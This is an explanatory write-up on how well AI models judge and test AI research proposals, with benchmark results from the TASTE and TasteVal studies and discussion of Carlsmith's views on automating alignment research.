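Clearer writing and more context might remove the first four causes, which account for 37 per cent of the disagreements. The next two account for 44 per cent and would be harder to remove. An overseer could split "Is this a good proposal?" into separate questions about importance, tractability and novelty, and each would probably be easier to answer. But two people who agreed on all three answers might still choose different proposals if they combined the answers differently.

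Handing these judgements to models doesn't yet solve the problem. The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60 per cent of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between about 40 and 60 per cent, and the other 18 models all scored within that range. Claude Fable 5's score was still 17 percentage points below the estimate for experienced researchers.

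Some of the models' errors came from having too much context. The models favoured proposals that answered the original question closely, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the rise amounts to about three more correct choices.

The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. They had 90 minutes to read and 60 minutes to discuss every 15 proposals, or only ten minutes per proposal. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might well have increased agreement. But the Factored Cognition Hypothesis also allows ten minutes for a subtask, so the results are still a reason for caution about judgements made in that time.

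Models do much better when they can find out whether an idea works. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing time for experiments and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

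The two tests used different models and tasks, so the contrast isn't a controlled comparison. But it fits Carlsmith's distinction, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, between research that people can check through experiments or formal methods and more conceptual research. Carlsmith is more optimistic about safely automating the first kind, and suggests doing a lot of it to help automate the rest. Some parts of a safety assessment could be checked in these ways, such as whether an experiment's code does what its description says. People would still have to judge whether the experiment reveals anything about a different model.
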